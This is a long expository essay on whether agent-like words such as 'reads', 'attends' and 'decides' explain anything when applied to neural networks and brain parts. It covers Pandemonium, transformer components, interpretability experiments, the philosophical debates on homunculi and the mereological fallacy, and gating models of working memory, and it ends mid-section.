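# Homunculi and human-like language in descriptions of what happens inside neural networks

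## Agent words and the arithmetic beneath them

An artificial neural network is a program that turns one set of numbers into another through a long series of multiplications and additions. Researchers often describe these networks and their parts with verbs that normally take a person as their subject. They say that a component looks for a word, reads it or suppresses it, or that a whole model plans. This habit is older than today's networks. *Pandemonium*, by the computer scientist Oliver Selfridge (1959), described a pattern-recognition machine as a crowd of demons that shout at one another, and Selfridge declined to apologise for the human terms. He had in mind problems that nobody can specify fully in advance, such as building a typewriter that takes dictation, though he did not claim that his design could do that.

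The demons form four levels. Data demons at the bottom hold the image. Above them, each computational demon measures one property of the image, such as how much of it consists of slanting strokes. Each cognitive demon represents one letter of the alphabet and shouts louder the better the measurements fit that letter. A single decision demon at the top picks the letter whose demon shouts loudest.

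The demons' shouting is arithmetic, as an invented example shows. Suppose the machine distinguishes three letters, A, H and V, and takes three measurements of an untidy capital A. Each cognitive demon is a list of three weights.

| Measurement | Value for this drawing | Weight for A | Weight for H | Weight for V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slanting strokes | 0.8 | 3 | −2 | 3 |
| Upright strokes | 0.3 | −2 | 3 | −2 |
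| Crossbar | 1.0 | 1 | 1 | −2 |

The shout for A is the sum of each value multiplied by its weight: 2.4 − 0.6 + 1.0 = 2.8. The same calculation gives 0.3 for H and −0.2 for V. The decision demon is an instruction to find the largest of these three numbers, which is the one for A.

Selfridge proposed to start with guessed weights and improve them. Suppose the next A is narrow, with nearly upright sides, so that the measurements are 0.4, 0.6 and 1.0. The sums are now 1.0 for A and 2.0 for H, so the machine wrongly outputs H. One simple correction is to add half of each measurement to the corresponding weight for A and subtract the same amount from the corresponding weight for H. On the same drawing, A now gets 1.76 and H gets 1.24. We might naturally say that the A-demon has learned to shout at narrow A's, which here means that its three weights rose by 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5.

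In a footnote, Selfridge described the top demon's choice in engineering terms. A radio receiver that picks up a noisy message can compare it with every message the sender might have sent and pick the one at the smallest squared distance. That squared distance is the energy of the received signal, plus the energy of the candidate, minus twice a weighted sum of the received signal whose weights come from the candidate. The first term is the same for every candidate. If the candidates also have equal energy, the nearest one has the largest weighted sum, so choosing it is the same procedure as picking the loudest demon.

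Selfridge wanted parts that work in parallel, partly because a set of nearly independent modules is easier to modify than a machine in which everything affects everything else at once. A demon with one job and one number to report is a fair picture of such a module, so the image is useful, but readers who prefer the table can use it instead without losing anything.

Some inner agents are harder to remove. In an old account of sight, the eyes send an image to the brain, and something inside looks at it much as a person looks at a film. This viewer is a homunculus (Latin for "little man"), an inner agent that already has the ability it is meant to explain. The account doesn't explain how a person sees because it doesn't explain how the viewer sees, and adding another viewer inside the first would only postpone the question again.

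This charge no longer applies to the A-demon once someone writes down its weights. The demon only multiplies and adds, and the recognition comes from the way many such sums feed one comparison. If Selfridge had written only that a demon in the machine knows an A when it sees one, the word "demon" would have named a homunculus. The word therefore does not settle whether an explanation is empty. One has to look for the simpler account underneath, and philosophers disagree about how much even that account excuses.

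### Naming an operation, ascribing a mental state, borrowing a brain

Agent words in descriptions of networks have at least three uses. They can name an operation. For example, "this layer reads the vector" can mean that the layer multiplies a list of numbers by a table of learned weights. They can also ascribe a mental state, as in "the model knows that the speaker is lying", or compare the network to a brain, as in "each neuron in the network detects one thing, like a cell in the visual cortex."

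The claim that a network multiplies numbers needs different evidence from the claim that it knows someone is lying. Anyone with access to the program can check whether the multiplication takes place. Showing that the network knows something takes more, because a person who knows that someone is lying can normally act on it, mention it when asked, and give up the belief when shown to be wrong. A single measurement inside a network establishes none of these abilities. A description borrowed from neuroscience may misdescribe the network, or may already have been wrong about the brain.

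Pandemonium has also been likened to the brain in this way. In the demonstration of the model for Oxford University Press's textbook *Sensation & Perception, 4e*, students read that its structure turned out to mimic the brain's "in some important ways". The table of weights above works equally well whether or not the resemblance is real.

A borrowed idea that caused more trouble was the "neuron doctrine", the view in neuroscience that the individual nerve cell is the structural and functional unit of the nervous system. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) describes early studies of single artificial neurons as a homage to it. (Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to work out how a trained network produces its results.) Researchers then found that single neurons in both artificial and biological networks respond to several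 unrelated kinds of thing, a property they call polysemanticity, so the doctrine failed for both.

### The parts of a transformer

Most current arguments about agent words concern the transformer, the type of network behind language models such as GPT-2 and Claude. Such a model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) uses the example "A report about the Impressionists", which the model continues with the singular verb "has" even though the nearest noun is plural.

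The program first splits the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and looks up a vector (a long list of numbers) for each token in a table. The model then keeps one vector at each token position and changes it only by adding other vectors. Researchers call this running total at each position the residual stream, though the name suggests something that flows.

The terms come from the layers, which operate one after another. Each layer has two blocks, an attention block and a feed-forward block. (A rescaling step before each block keeps the numbers in a convenient range.)

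The attention block consists of several attention heads, the only components that carry information from one position to another. At a given position, a head computes a score for that position and every earlier one, and converts the scores into weights that add up to one. It then multiplies the vector at each of these positions by a learned matrix and adds the weighted sum of the results to the residual stream at the original position. A head at "Impressionists" that gives a large weight to "report" can bring over numbers that mark the subject as singular.

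Ferrando and colleagues describe the same steps in the field's usual language. In their description, a head reads from the residual stream at earlier positions, "decides which positions to attend to", gathers information there and writes it to the current position. Reading and gathering are multiplications by learned matrices and a weighted sum, and writing is addition. "Decides" sounds most like a mental act, but here it refers only to the step that turns scores into weights. Taken literally, the word would suggest that the head considered alternatives, and the arithmetic includes no such step.

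The feed-forward block works on each position separately. It multiplies the position's vector by a matrix, which produces a set of weighted sums like the A-demon's. It then passes each sum through a fixed non-linear function (a common one sets negative numbers to zero) and multiplies the results by a second matrix to produce the vector that it adds to the stream. Ferrando and colleagues use "neurons" to mean the numbers just after the non-linear function. They also relay an interpretation of the block as a kind of memory, in which a neuron's incoming weights detect a pattern and its outgoing weights are a stored vector, added to the total in proportion to how strongly the pattern is present.

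After the last layer, one more matrix turns the vector at the final position into a score for each token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. Because every component contributed by addition, each score is the sum of one part from each head, one from each feed-forward block and one from the original token. Suppose one head adds 1.5 to the score of "has" and 0.3 to the score of "have". With all other contributions fixed, that head multiplies the odds of "has" against "have" by *e* to the power 1.2, or about 3.3. A researcher may describe these two numbers by saying that the head "votes for" the singular verb. They cover only the head's direct effect, since its output also changes what the later layers compute.

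Researchers use two more terms, feature and circuit, for things they find in a trained model that its designers did not label. A feature is a direction in the network's activations (the numbers it computes for a particular input) that corresponds to a recognisable property, such as "the subject is singular". The activations for one input can combine many features in different strengths. A circuit is a set of connected components that together produce a particular behaviour, such as the heads and neurons that make a verb agree with its subject.

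Early interest in neurons had a mathematical reason as well as a biological one. Ferrando and colleagues explain that where one matrix directly follows another, it is possible to rotate all the vectors in between and build the reverse rotation into the second matrix without changing the output. There is therefore no particular reason to expect any single number in those vectors to have its own meaning. A non-linear function that acts on each neuron separately removes this freedom, which makes neurons a more promising place to look. In practice, though, many neurons have several meanings, as do attention heads, which is a reason to look for directions instead. Sharkey and colleagues add that some representations may extend over several layers, so the architecture's own units may be the wrong ones for describing what a model has learned.

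### Ablation, patching, steering and probes

Claims about what a component does rest on a few kinds of experiment.

In an ablation, researchers remove or neutralise part of a model or its input and measure how the output changes. They can delete an input token and use the change in the answer's probability to estimate the token's importance, or replace an attention head's output with zeros or with its average.

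Patching replaces an activation from one run of the model with the corresponding activation from a run on a different input. If inserting a vector from the run on "Reports about the Impressionists" into the run on "A report about the Impressionists" shifts the prediction from "has" to "have", that vector carried information about whether the subject was singular or plural.

Steering means adding a chosen direction to the activations while the model runs. Adding a direction that represents a plural subject should make "have" more probable, whatever the sentence.

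A probe is a small separate model, often a single weighted sum, that researchers train to predict a property from a network's activations. If a probe can predict whether a subject is singular, the activations contain that information, but the network may not use it. For this reason, Sharkey and colleagues warn that probes detect correlations rather than causal variables.

### What depends on the word

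"Reads" is harmless shorthand when a writer could replace it with "multiplies by a matrix" and keep every conclusion. The test for an agent word is whether any conclusion depends on its ordinary meaning in a way that the arithmetic does not support.

This happens easily with "attends." What a person attends to most is usually what matters most to what they do next. The same can't be assumed of the weights in an attention head because, as Ferrando and colleagues point out, the weights alone leave out the size of the vectors they multiply. A weight of 0.8 on a vector of length 0.1 contributes a vector of length 0.08, while a weight of 0.2 on a vector of length 2 contributes one of length 0.4, five times as long. Someone who assumed that the word with the highest attention weight influenced the model most would be wrong in this example.

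Verbs that name a whole task can mislead readers about the method. Some small transformers add numbers, in the sense that they produce the right sums. Sharkey and colleagues describe one that does modular addition, which is addition on a clock face, where 9 plus 5 makes 2. A person might do this with ordinary carrying, but the network had learned a procedure built on Fourier transforms, which use waves to represent numbers, and researchers understood it only in retrospect. It was correct to say that the network adds, but anyone who then searched it for a carried digit would not have found one.

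The same review warns against assuming that language models produce text by processes like those of human writers, even when the results look alike. One of its reasons is that a model a hundredth the size of GPT-3 already predicts the next token better than people do. The assumption might be right for some parts of the process, but Sharkey and colleagues observe that even then it would explain little, because nobody has a mechanistic account of how people write either.

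## The dispute over little agents inside the head

Ten years before Selfridge published his demons, the British philosopher Gilbert Ryle attacked a popular way of explaining intelligence. In *The Concept of Mind* (1949) he described a "legend" on which an act is intelligent because a piece of thinking comes first and steers it. A chess player makes a good move, on this view, because she has first considered some rule about good moves. The trouble comes from combining four premises:

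1. People sometimes act intelligently.
2. An act is intelligent only if the person first considers how to do it.
3. Considering how to do something is itself an act, which people can perform intelligently or stupidly.
4. The considering can make the later act intelligent only if it is intelligent too.

It follows that the chess player had to consider how to consider her move, and before that how to consider how to consider it, so she could never begin. Endless series are often harmless, as with the whole numbers, but this one is vicious because each act gets its intelligence from an earlier act and none has any of its own. The series arises from the premise that every intelligent act needs earlier thought, which Ryle rejected. He argued that thinking is itself something people do well or badly, and that they can do it well without first thinking about how to think.

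The same problem arises for a viewer inside the head who watches the eyes' images. If all seeing requires an inner viewer who sees, that viewer needs another viewer inside it, and so on without end. Later defenders of homunculi stopped the series, roughly, by keeping the inner part but denying that it sees.

Anthony Kenny gave the mistake its usual name in "The Homunculus Fallacy" (1971), though he meant something broader than an endless regress. He began with Ludwig Wittgenstein's remark that we can say only of a living human being, or of something that behaves like one, that it sees, is deaf or is conscious. Kenny used the name for applying such words recklessly to things that are too unlike a human being, such as brains or electrical systems. He conceded that this use of a word is not strictly a fallacy, but he thought that it leads to fallacious arguments. For example, a reader who learns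 that the brain "sees" an edge may start to wonder where in the brain the picture is. Saying that a thermostat feels cold would also count as Kenny's fallacy, even though it doesn't put one viewer inside another.

### Parts and wholes

In *Philosophical Foundations of Neuroscience* (2003), the neuroscientist Max Bennett and the philosopher Peter Hacker made this complaint about neuroscience as a whole. They accused neuroscientists of a "mereological fallacy" (mereology is the study of parts and wholes), the mistake of ascribing to a part something that makes sense only of the whole, as in "the brain decides". The philosophers Daniel Dennett and John Searle wrote replies, which were published with Bennett and Hacker's response in *Neuroscience and Philosophy* (2007).

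In *Reply to Professor Dennett and Professor Searle*, Bennett and Hacker (2006) compare the brain to a part of a clock. A bracket clock keeps time, but its fusée, a cone-shaped pulley that evens out the pull of the spring, does not. Keeping time is wholly mechanical, so the example involves nothing mysterious. They also accept that some psychological words apply to parts of the body, because a leg can hurt.

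Bennett and Hacker exclude words like "believes" because people learn and apply such words on the basis of behaviour. When a small child sees the cat run under the sofa and goes to look for it, we say that she thinks the cat is there. A region of her brain cannot go and look, or seem puzzled when the cat has gone. Nothing the region does could count as showing a belief, so Bennett and Hacker conclude that ascribing one to it is not merely false but senseless. They deny that this is behaviourism, since they accept that a person can be in pain and hide it. They require only that pain be something the creature could show.

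They make a similar argument about information. An expert can derive information from tree rings, although nobody encoded a message in them. They say a code exists only where its users have agreed on its conventions, so even if researchers can derive information from a brain, that does not show that the brain encodes it.

Searle objected that the brain is part of a person's body, not of the person, so saying that the brain thinks, if it is a mistake, is not a mistake about parts and wholes. Bennett and Hacker answer that a brain is as much a part of a human being as a leg is. *Behind the Mereological Fallacy* (2012), like Searle, questions whether brains are parts of persons, but it keeps the conclusion that brains do not think in the sense that people do. The fallacy may therefore be misnamed, but renaming it would not make "the brain thinks" any clearer.

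Searle also thought that nobody who accepted Bennett and Hacker's view could investigate how brain processes cause visual experience. They replied that scientists can still study which neural structures an animal needs in order to see. In *Do Brains Think?*, Humphries traces the disagreement to what each side expects from a causal account: Searle wants conditions sufficient for consciousness, while Bennett and Hacker look for necessary ones.

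Dennett's defence, quoted at length in the Better Movement blog post *Does The Brain Think?*, was more practical. He argues that parts of the brain engage in processes "strikingly like guessing, deciding, believing", and that this way of talking has helped scientists in many fields find testable hypotheses. He agrees that it would be a fallacy to credit a part of the brain with full belief, but he ascribes to it a weakened kind of belief, without everyday implications such as responsibility and comprehension.

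It is hard to say what a psychological word still means once it has been weakened to apply to parts of a brain. Bennett and Hacker allow that a little girl can "sort of" believe that her father is a doctor, because she does some of the things that believers do, such as saying so and pointing to his office when someone asks where the doctor is. A part of a brain does none of these things. They ask Dennett for an experiment that would show that the girl's prefrontal cortex sort of believes the cat is under the sofa. They also attack the linguist Noam Chomsky's "cognizing", an extended notion of knowledge that Dennett recommended. People who cognize a rule of grammar in Chomsky's sense cannot state it, never learned it and do not recognise it when they hear it. A word weakened this much no longer supports the inferences that made it attractive.

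Their best example concerns patients whose surgeons have cut the corpus callosum, the bundle of fibres connecting the two halves of the brain. The neuroscientists Roger Sperry and Michael Gazzaniga explained these patients' odd behaviour in experiments by saying that one half does not know what the other can see. According to Bennett and Hacker, the cut fibres and the location of different functions in the two halves explain part of the behaviour, but saying that a half knows or does not know something only redescribes the rest and hides that nobody has explained it. Dennett accepts that this can happen. In the passages that Better Movement quotes, he names the psychologist Stephen Kosslyn as someone who read too much into talk of images in the brain.

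Dennett does better on the question of maps. Neighbouring points in the visual field correspond to neighbouring patterns of activity in the visual cortex, and he regards it as an empirical question whether these patterns function as images. Bennett and Hacker object that a mapping is not a map, because a map needs a reader who knows its conventions. That is true of a road map, but an experiment could test whether later stages of processing depend on the spatial layout of the activity, whatever we call that layout.

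Bennett and Hacker hold that a computer no more calculates than a slide rule does, because calculating requires a grasp of concepts and rules. In their view, saying that a computer thinks is a mistake, but not a mereological one, because the computer is not part of an animal. The mereological objection would not apply to "the model plans" either, since the phrase ascribes planning to a whole system, so anyone who objects to it needs another reason.

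### From a face to a comparison of numbers

Dennett also argued in favor of inner agents. A researcher can divide a person into simpler subsystems, each with some of the person's abilities, and then divide those again, until the agents are "so stupid that they can be replaced by a machine". Replacing an inner agent in this way is usually called "discharging" it. The series is finite, so Ryle's regress does not arise. Fred Attneave and Jerry Fodor had defended similar ideas in the 1960s, and Dennett developed his in *Brainstorms* (1978).

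A hypothetical program recognises two people, Maria and Joan, in photographs. Saying that it contains a face-recogniser does not explain how it does this. We could replace the recogniser with three simpler agents, one that finds the face, one that measures it and one that compares the measurements with those of people it knows.

The agent that finds the face can be a program with no knowledge of faces. Eyes are usually darker than cheeks, so the program can subtract the average brightness of one strip of pixels from that of the strip just below it. Over eyes and cheeks this might give 170 − 90 = 80, and over a blank wall 200 − 197 = 3. The program repeats the subtraction across the picture and picks the place with the largest result.

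The program measures the face by taking the darkest point in each half of the upper strip as an eye and finding the mouth by a similar rule. It then divides each distance by the width of the face, so the size of the photograph doesn't matter. It stores the people it "knows" as two columns of numbers.

| Distance as a share of the face's width | Photograph | Stored for Maria | Stored for Joan |
|---|---|---|---|
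| Between the eyes | 0.46 | 0.45 | 0.41 |
| From eyes to mouth | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| Across the mouth | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.44 |

For each person, the program squares the three differences and adds up the squares. The total is 0.0009 for Maria and 0.0050 for Joan. The program outputs the name with the smaller total if that total is below some limit, say 0.002, so that most strangers get no name. A small electronic circuit can find the smaller of two binary numbers of equal length just by comparing their digits from the left until they differ.

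None of these steps recognises anybody, and a patient person could carry them all out on paper without knowing that the numbers came from a face. But the program can only put one of two names to a photograph, while someone who recognises Maria can usually greet her, remember where they last met and pick her out from behind. The discharge succeeds for the naming task but leaves the rest of what "recognises" normally implies unexplained.

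To explain why the parts must be simpler than the whole, people often compare a clever homunculus to the doctor in Molière's comedy who says that a potion makes people sleep because it has a sleep-inducing power. Sober (1982) rejects this comparison in *Why Must Homunculi Be So Stupid?* If surgeons opened someone's head and found intelligent little men connected to the eyes and muscles, the discovery would explain a great deal, including how that person avoids walking into walls. In Sober's view, the claim that such men exist is outrageously false, whereas the doctor's remark is true but tells us almost nothing.

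Sober argues that the real fault in explaining an ability by a homunculus with the same ability is that this can explain a single event but not the kind of process involved. An animal may digest its dinner partly because a parasite in its gut can digest it. This could explain well what happened to the dinner, but not what digestion is, because the parasite digests too. Likewise, a clever homunculus could explain why someone now sees a page, but not what seeing is. Similarly, when a language model passes sums to a calculator program, the calculator explains how the model produced a particular answer, but someone who wants to know how a machine can add at all has to look at how the calculator works.

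Discharge meets the criticism that inner agents explain nothing, since in the end the steps explain the ability without them. It does not show that the agent words made sense along the way. Bennett and Hacker could accept every number in the table and still deny that any part of the program looked for a face. Dennett could reply that a programmer is more likely to think of the subtraction after asking how a part might look for a face. These positions are compatible, because Dennett's reply is about how people find an explanation and Bennett and Hacker's objection is about what their sentences mean.

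The two sides disagree about unfinished explanations, and on these the split-brain example seems to favour Bennett and Hacker. Until someone can say what a hemisphere's "ignorance" consists of, beyond the behaviour that suggested the word, using it is at best a guess about where to look for an explanation.

### Who assigns the zeros and ones?

Searle had attacked discharge from another direction in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?* (1990). He imagines a computer multiplying six by eight, and replaces an agent that can multiply with one that can only add, then with one that can only convert numbers to binary, and finally with agents that only say "zero" and "one". Most defenders of discharge stop there, but Searle objects that a voltage counts as a zero only because someone interprets it that way, even though its physical properties don't depend on an observer. The homunculus is still present,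 as the user outside the machine. This is no problem for an ordinary computer, but a brain has no such user.

Preston separates two of Searle's arguments that readers easily confuse. The first is that anything would count as a computer. Searle suggests that the wall behind him is running the word processor WordStar, because some pattern in the movements of its molecules matches the structure of the program. The second, which Searle considers deeper, is that computation depends on an observer even if walls do not count as computers.

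He grants that a tighter definition of computation could probably exclude the wall, such as one that requires programmability and the right causal relations between states. The face program meets both conditions. If someone swaps Maria's stored column with Joan's, the same photograph produces the other name. Nobody can do this with the wall, because a person who already knows what WordStar does has to choose the molecules that match it.

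Searle would answer that the stored columns are still numbers only under someone's interpretation. But which physical state causes which other state does not depend on interpretation, and he accepts that scientists might discover in a brain a pattern of events with the same form as a running program. He denies that such a pattern would explain anything by itself. A word processor simulates a typewriter, but no one thinks that typewriters work by running a word processor. These two machines, however, share only their outputs and work quite differently inside. If experiments showed that the causes inside two systems corresponded step by step, we would learn something from the shared pattern about how both work. Searle's argument therefore most damages explanations that rest only on matching outputs.

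We can say that an artificial network multiplies matrices because engineers decided which physical states of the chip stand for which numbers. But no engineer decided that a certain direction in the activations stands for "the subject is singular". *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) borrows the distinction between vehicle and content from the philosophy of representation. The vehicle is the thing inside the system that carries information, such as the direction, and the content is what it represents, such as whether the subject is singular or plural. Researchers use the word "feature" for both, so "we found a feature" can mean that they found a direction, or that they know what the network uses it to represent.

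According to Williams and colleagues, something inside a model is a feature in the full sense only if it matches something outside the model and the model uses that match to do its task. Tree rings match past events, but the tree doesn't use the match. A probe may likewise find a match that the model doesn't use, so steering is the better test of whether it does.

### Taking the verbs literally

The philosopher Carrie Figdor rejects the assumption, shared by most of the others, that psychological verbs change or lose their meaning when applied to anything other than a person. In *Pieces of Mind* (2018) she argues that scientists may be speaking literally when they say that fruit flies decide or that neurons learn.

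Figdor's argument starts from mathematical models. Models of decision-making that psychologists apply to people also fit fruit flies, and a model of learning also fits neurons. She reasons that if a model describes deciding in people, it also describes deciding in the flies it fits, and that "decide" refers to the same property in both. She compares such verbs with "gold", a word people used long before chemists found out what makes something gold. Scientists could similarly discover that deciding is more widespread than people thought.

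Her chapter on Bennett and Hacker, *The Nonsense View*, argues that their criticism fails by their own standards and that neuroscientists who know of it don't endorse it. The scientists' refusal to endorse it is some evidence against the criticism, because Bennett and Hacker appeal to the rules for using words correctly. Those rules may have changed when many competent speakers use a word in a new way without confusion.

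It is harder to accept that two things share a property because the same model fits both. The same equation describes a cup of tea cooling and a capacitor losing its charge, and no one infers that the capacitor is cooling. A model of decision-making may capture how long people take and how often they err, but leave out their ability to give reasons or regret the choice. Whether a fly decides then depends on which of these features are part of deciding, and an equation can't settle that. Still, Figdor's argument shifts some of the burden of proof to critics. Once a detailed model fits both cases, they should be able to say what the simpler case lacks.

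### Predicting the whole without looking inside

Dennett's tolerance of agent words comes from his account of how we predict complicated things. *True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) distinguishes three strategies, which he calls stances. When we take the physical stance towards an alarm clock, we predict what it will do from its materials and the laws of physics. When we take the design stance, which is quicker, we assume that the clock works as its makers intended and predict that it will ring at the time it is set for. When we take the intentional stance towards a system, we treat it as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and predict that it will do whatever serves those wants.

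Predicting behaviour from beliefs and desires works well for a chess computer. We can predict that it won't take our knight because it "knows" that it would lose its rook a few moves later and "wants" to avoid that. Dennett excludes a lectern, even though we could say that it stays where it is because it believes it stands at the centre of the civilised world and wants to remain there. We already knew that it would not move, so attributing these beliefs to it gives us no predictive power.

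Dennett denies that this makes belief a matter of convenience. People are free to adopt the stance or not, he argues, but whether it succeeds is an objective fact. He imagines Martians who can predict a stockbroker's every movement from the particles in his body. They would miss a real pattern if they did not see that many other finger movements and sounds would also have placed an order for 500 shares, with much the same effect on the market. The same answer can be given to Searle, because it implies that the pattern exists whether or not anyone decides to look for it.

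Dennett's claims for the stance varied in strength. *Dennett on Intentional Systems* (2011) quotes a passage from *Brainstorms* in which he says that we can decide on practical grounds whether something is an intentional system, without asking whether it really has beliefs. In *True Believers* he makes the stronger claim that having beliefs is nothing more than being reliably predictable in this way. A reader can use the stance and still reject this stronger claim.

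On either version, successfully predicting a whole system's behavior does not tell us what its parts do. Dennett counts the strategy's neutrality about implementation as a strength, because it lets us predict things whose insides we do not understand. Imagine two chess programs that both leave the knight alone. One works through the possible continuations, and the other looks up the position in an enormous table prepared in advance. Saying that the program "knows that it would lose its rook" predicts both equally well, but a researcher who searched for the part that considers the next few moves would find it in only one of them. The network that adds by Fourier transforms is a real example of a system whose behavior we can predict this way without learning how its parts work.

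A system's behaviour does limit what can be inside it. Dennett points out that a simple thermostat's control mechanism could just as well regulate the water in a tank, so there is little reason to say that its states are about heat. If the thermostat could also see people shiver, work out from geography that it was probably somewhere cold, and buy its own fuel, it would need a complicated inner structure suited to hardly any other job. Versatile behaviour is therefore a reason to expect rich internal organisation, but it does not show what each component does.

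### Borrowed expectations and five questions

A comparison with a person or a brain creates expectations, some of which may be wrong. The philosopher of science Mary Hesse offered a way to sort them in *Models and Analogies in Science* (1966), using the comparison between gas molecules and billiard balls. Both move and collide, so these properties belong to the positive analogy. Colour belongs to the negative analogy because only the balls have it. If scientists do not yet know whether a property is shared, it belongs to the neutral analogy, which is the useful part for research because it suggests what to test.

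Artificial neurons resemble nerve cells in combining many inputs into one response, but a transformer's neurons each produce a single number, while most nerve cells fire a series of electrical pulses. The neuron doctrine, by contrast, was wrong about both artificial networks and brains. Writers make a mistake when they treat an untested similarity between the two as an established one.

The arguments in this dispute suggest five questions to ask about a sentence such as "this head looks for the subject of the verb".

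1. Which operation does the word name? For an attention head, "looks for" can stand for a calculation that gives some positions higher scores than others. If nobody can name an operation, the sentence may still be a useful guess, but it is not yet an explanation.
2. Does anything predictive vanish when that operation replaces the word? If the scores predict everything that "looks for" predicts, the word is shorthand. If the word predicts more, for instance that the head will keep searching when the subject is missing, someone has to test the extra prediction.
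3. Does the part need the very ability that we set out to explain? A head that finds the subject by recognising subjects leaves us with Sober's parasite. It may explain one correct verb, but not how a network can recognise a subject.
4. Does the network use the information, or only the researcher? For this head, researchers would have to change the scores and see whether the verb changes with them.
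5. Which predictions borrowed from people or brains did researchers test, and which failed? A person who looks for something usually knows what would count as finding it and notices when it is not there. Neither follows from the fact that a head gives one position a higher score than another.

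## How neuroscience replaced an inner executive with a learned gate

Psychologists have spent decades trying to remove a homunculus from the theory of working memory, the ability to hold a few pieces of information in mind while using them. Alan Baddeley and Graham Hitch introduced it in 1974, after experiments in which students solved reasoning problems while remembering strings of spoken digits. If reasoning had depended entirely on the store that holds the digits, the students should have been unable to reason while remembering a long string. Baddeley (2012), in *Working Memory*, recalls that the heaviest load made them about 50 per cent slower, but they still got only about 5 per cent of the answers wrong.

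Baddeley and Hitch concluded that working memory has at least three parts. One store holds speech sounds, another holds visual and spatial information, and a "central executive" directs attention and makes decisions. They studied the speech store first because it looked easiest. Baddeley had almost finished a book on the theory, published in 1986, when he realised that he had written nothing about the executive. He filled the gap with a proposal by the psychologists Norman and Shallice, in which habits control routine actions, such as driving a familiar route to the office, and a supervisory system takes over when, for example, the road is closed. The proposal explains when the supervisor acts, but not how it finds another route.

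In *Exploring the Central Executive*, Baddeley conceded that critics could call the executive "little more than a homunculus". He defended it as a marker for things that still needed explaining. If researchers list the homunculus's functions, they can explain them one at a time until they no longer need the homunculus. Baddeley listed four: focusing attention, dividing it between two tasks, switching between tasks, and exchanging information with long-term memory.

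The list led to experiments that could count against it. For example, Baddeley suspected that the executive binds features, such as a colour and a shape, into one remembered object. Counting backwards in threes keeps the executive busy, so if he was right, it should have harmed memory for a red square more than memory for the colour or the shape alone. It harmed all three equally, and Baddeley gave up the idea that this kind of binding needs the executive. The placeholder was therefore more useful than its critics thought, but showing that one job doesn't need the executive does not explain how the executive does the others.

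### What controls the control neurons?

The same problem arises on a smaller scale in vision. *A model for selective visual attention predicts information routing* (Harnack, Ernst and Pawelzik, 2013) starts from the fact that many neurons in an early visual area send signals to the same neuron in a later one. The later neuron might fire 40 times a second when a face appears alone and 10 times a second when a cup does. When both appear and the viewer attends to neither, it would fire at roughly the average, 25 times a second. When the viewer attends to the face, the rate would return to about 40, as if the cup had gone, so some process must favour the signals from the face.

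In 1993 the neuroscientists Olshausen, Anderson and Van Essen proposed that "control neurons" do this job by steering visual information into a fixed frame. In a small example made up for this report, an image has five brightness values and the frame has room for three. One control neuron strengthens the connections that carry positions 1 to 3 into the frame, a second does this for positions 2 to 4, and a third for positions 3 to 5. If the image is 0, 0, 9, 2, 7, the third neuron delivers 9, 2, 7. If the object moves one place to the left, the second neuron delivers the same three numbers, so later stages can recognise the object without a separate detector for every location.

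But something has to activate the right control neuron. If that takes an agent who can see where the object is, the explanation again relies on a viewer inside the head. Rothenstein and Tsotsos (2014), in *Attentional Modulation and Selection*, find the same gap in models of attention generally. These models assume a number for the strength of attention and a choice of neurons to apply it to, without specifying where either comes from.

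In the miniature, we can add up the brightness that each control neuron would deliver and activate the one with the largest total. For the original image the totals are 9, 11 and 18, which correctly selects positions 3 to 5. After the object moves they are 11, 18 and 9, which selects positions 2 to 4. This rule finds a bright object on a dark background without recognising anything, but it can't select a dim object because of a person's goals, such as the keys they need to drive to work.

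Rothenstein and Tsotsos's Selective Tuning model selects what to attend to and changes neurons' responses in the same process. *A Unifying Mechanistic Model of Selective Attention in Spiking Neurons* describes another model, which routes information with simulated neurons and reproduces five kinds of attentional effect. Routing therefore doesn't need a little viewer. But to find the keys, the brain must also keep track of the current task, which raises the question of the executive again.

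### A store with a gate

In *Making Working Memory Work*, O'Reilly (2003) complained that the executive was a homunculus with "magical and unexplained powers". *Banishing the Homunculus* (Hazy, Frank and O'Reilly, 2006) describes PBWM, a computational model meant to replace it. The model starts from a conflict between working memory's need to take in new information quickly and its need to protect old information from whatever arrives next. A gate can meet both needs if it opens for useful information and stays shut the rest of the time.

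The stores are in the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain. They consist of small, fairly isolated groups of neurons called stripes, and Hazy and colleagues estimate that a person may have as many as 20,000. The neurons in a stripe excite one another, and each can switch into a state that keeps it active after the input ends.

The gates are in the basal ganglia, structures deep in the brain that also help to select movements. Cells in one of these structures constantly inhibit the thalamus, which would otherwise exchange excitation with the prefrontal cortex. "Go" neurons open a gate by inhibiting those cells. Excitation can then circulate and switch a stripe into a state that holds the current information. "NoGo" neurons keep the gate shut. Each stripe has its own loop through the basal ganglia, so one stripe can take in new information while another keeps what it has.

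Hazy and colleagues demonstrate this with a laboratory task called 1-2-AX. Digits and letters appear one at a time, and the participant presses a left-hand or right-hand button after each. If the last digit was 1, the participant should press the right-hand button for an X that comes straight after an A. If the last digit was 2, they should press it for a Y that comes straight after a B. In all other cases they should press the left-hand button. The participant has to remember the digit for a long time while the letters keep changing.

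The table shows a short sequence with one store for digits and one for letters. Its first four rows follow an illustration by Hazy and colleagues.

| Symbol | Gate to digit store | Gate to letter store | Stored afterwards | Button |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | opens | shut | 1 | left |
| C | shut | shut | 1 | left |
| A | shut | opens | 1, A | left |
| X | shut | shut | 1, A | right |
| 2 | opens | shut | 2, A | left |
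| A | shut | opens | 2, A | left |
| X | shut | shut | 2, A | left |

The same two letters, A and X, lead to different buttons because the stored digit has changed. A simple unit could do this by adding one point each for a stored 1, a stored A and an X on the screen, then triggering the right-hand button at three points. The first X brings the total to three, but the second brings it only to two. Another unit could do the same for 2, B and Y. The full task also requires clearing or replacing the stored letter after use. Otherwise, if another X came immediately after the first, the old A would still be stored and the unit would wrongly trigger the right-hand button again.

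### Learning when to open it

A programmer could specify by hand when the gate opens. The gate would work, but the programmer would have supplied the knowledge of what to store. Hazy and colleagues regard learning when to open the gate as the most important part of their attempt to remove the homunculus, because otherwise the gate would need an intelligent agent to operate it.

Learning to store a 1 is difficult because the stored 1 helps only several symbols later, when an A and an X arrive. The learning process must therefore assign credit to both the right earlier event and the right stripe.

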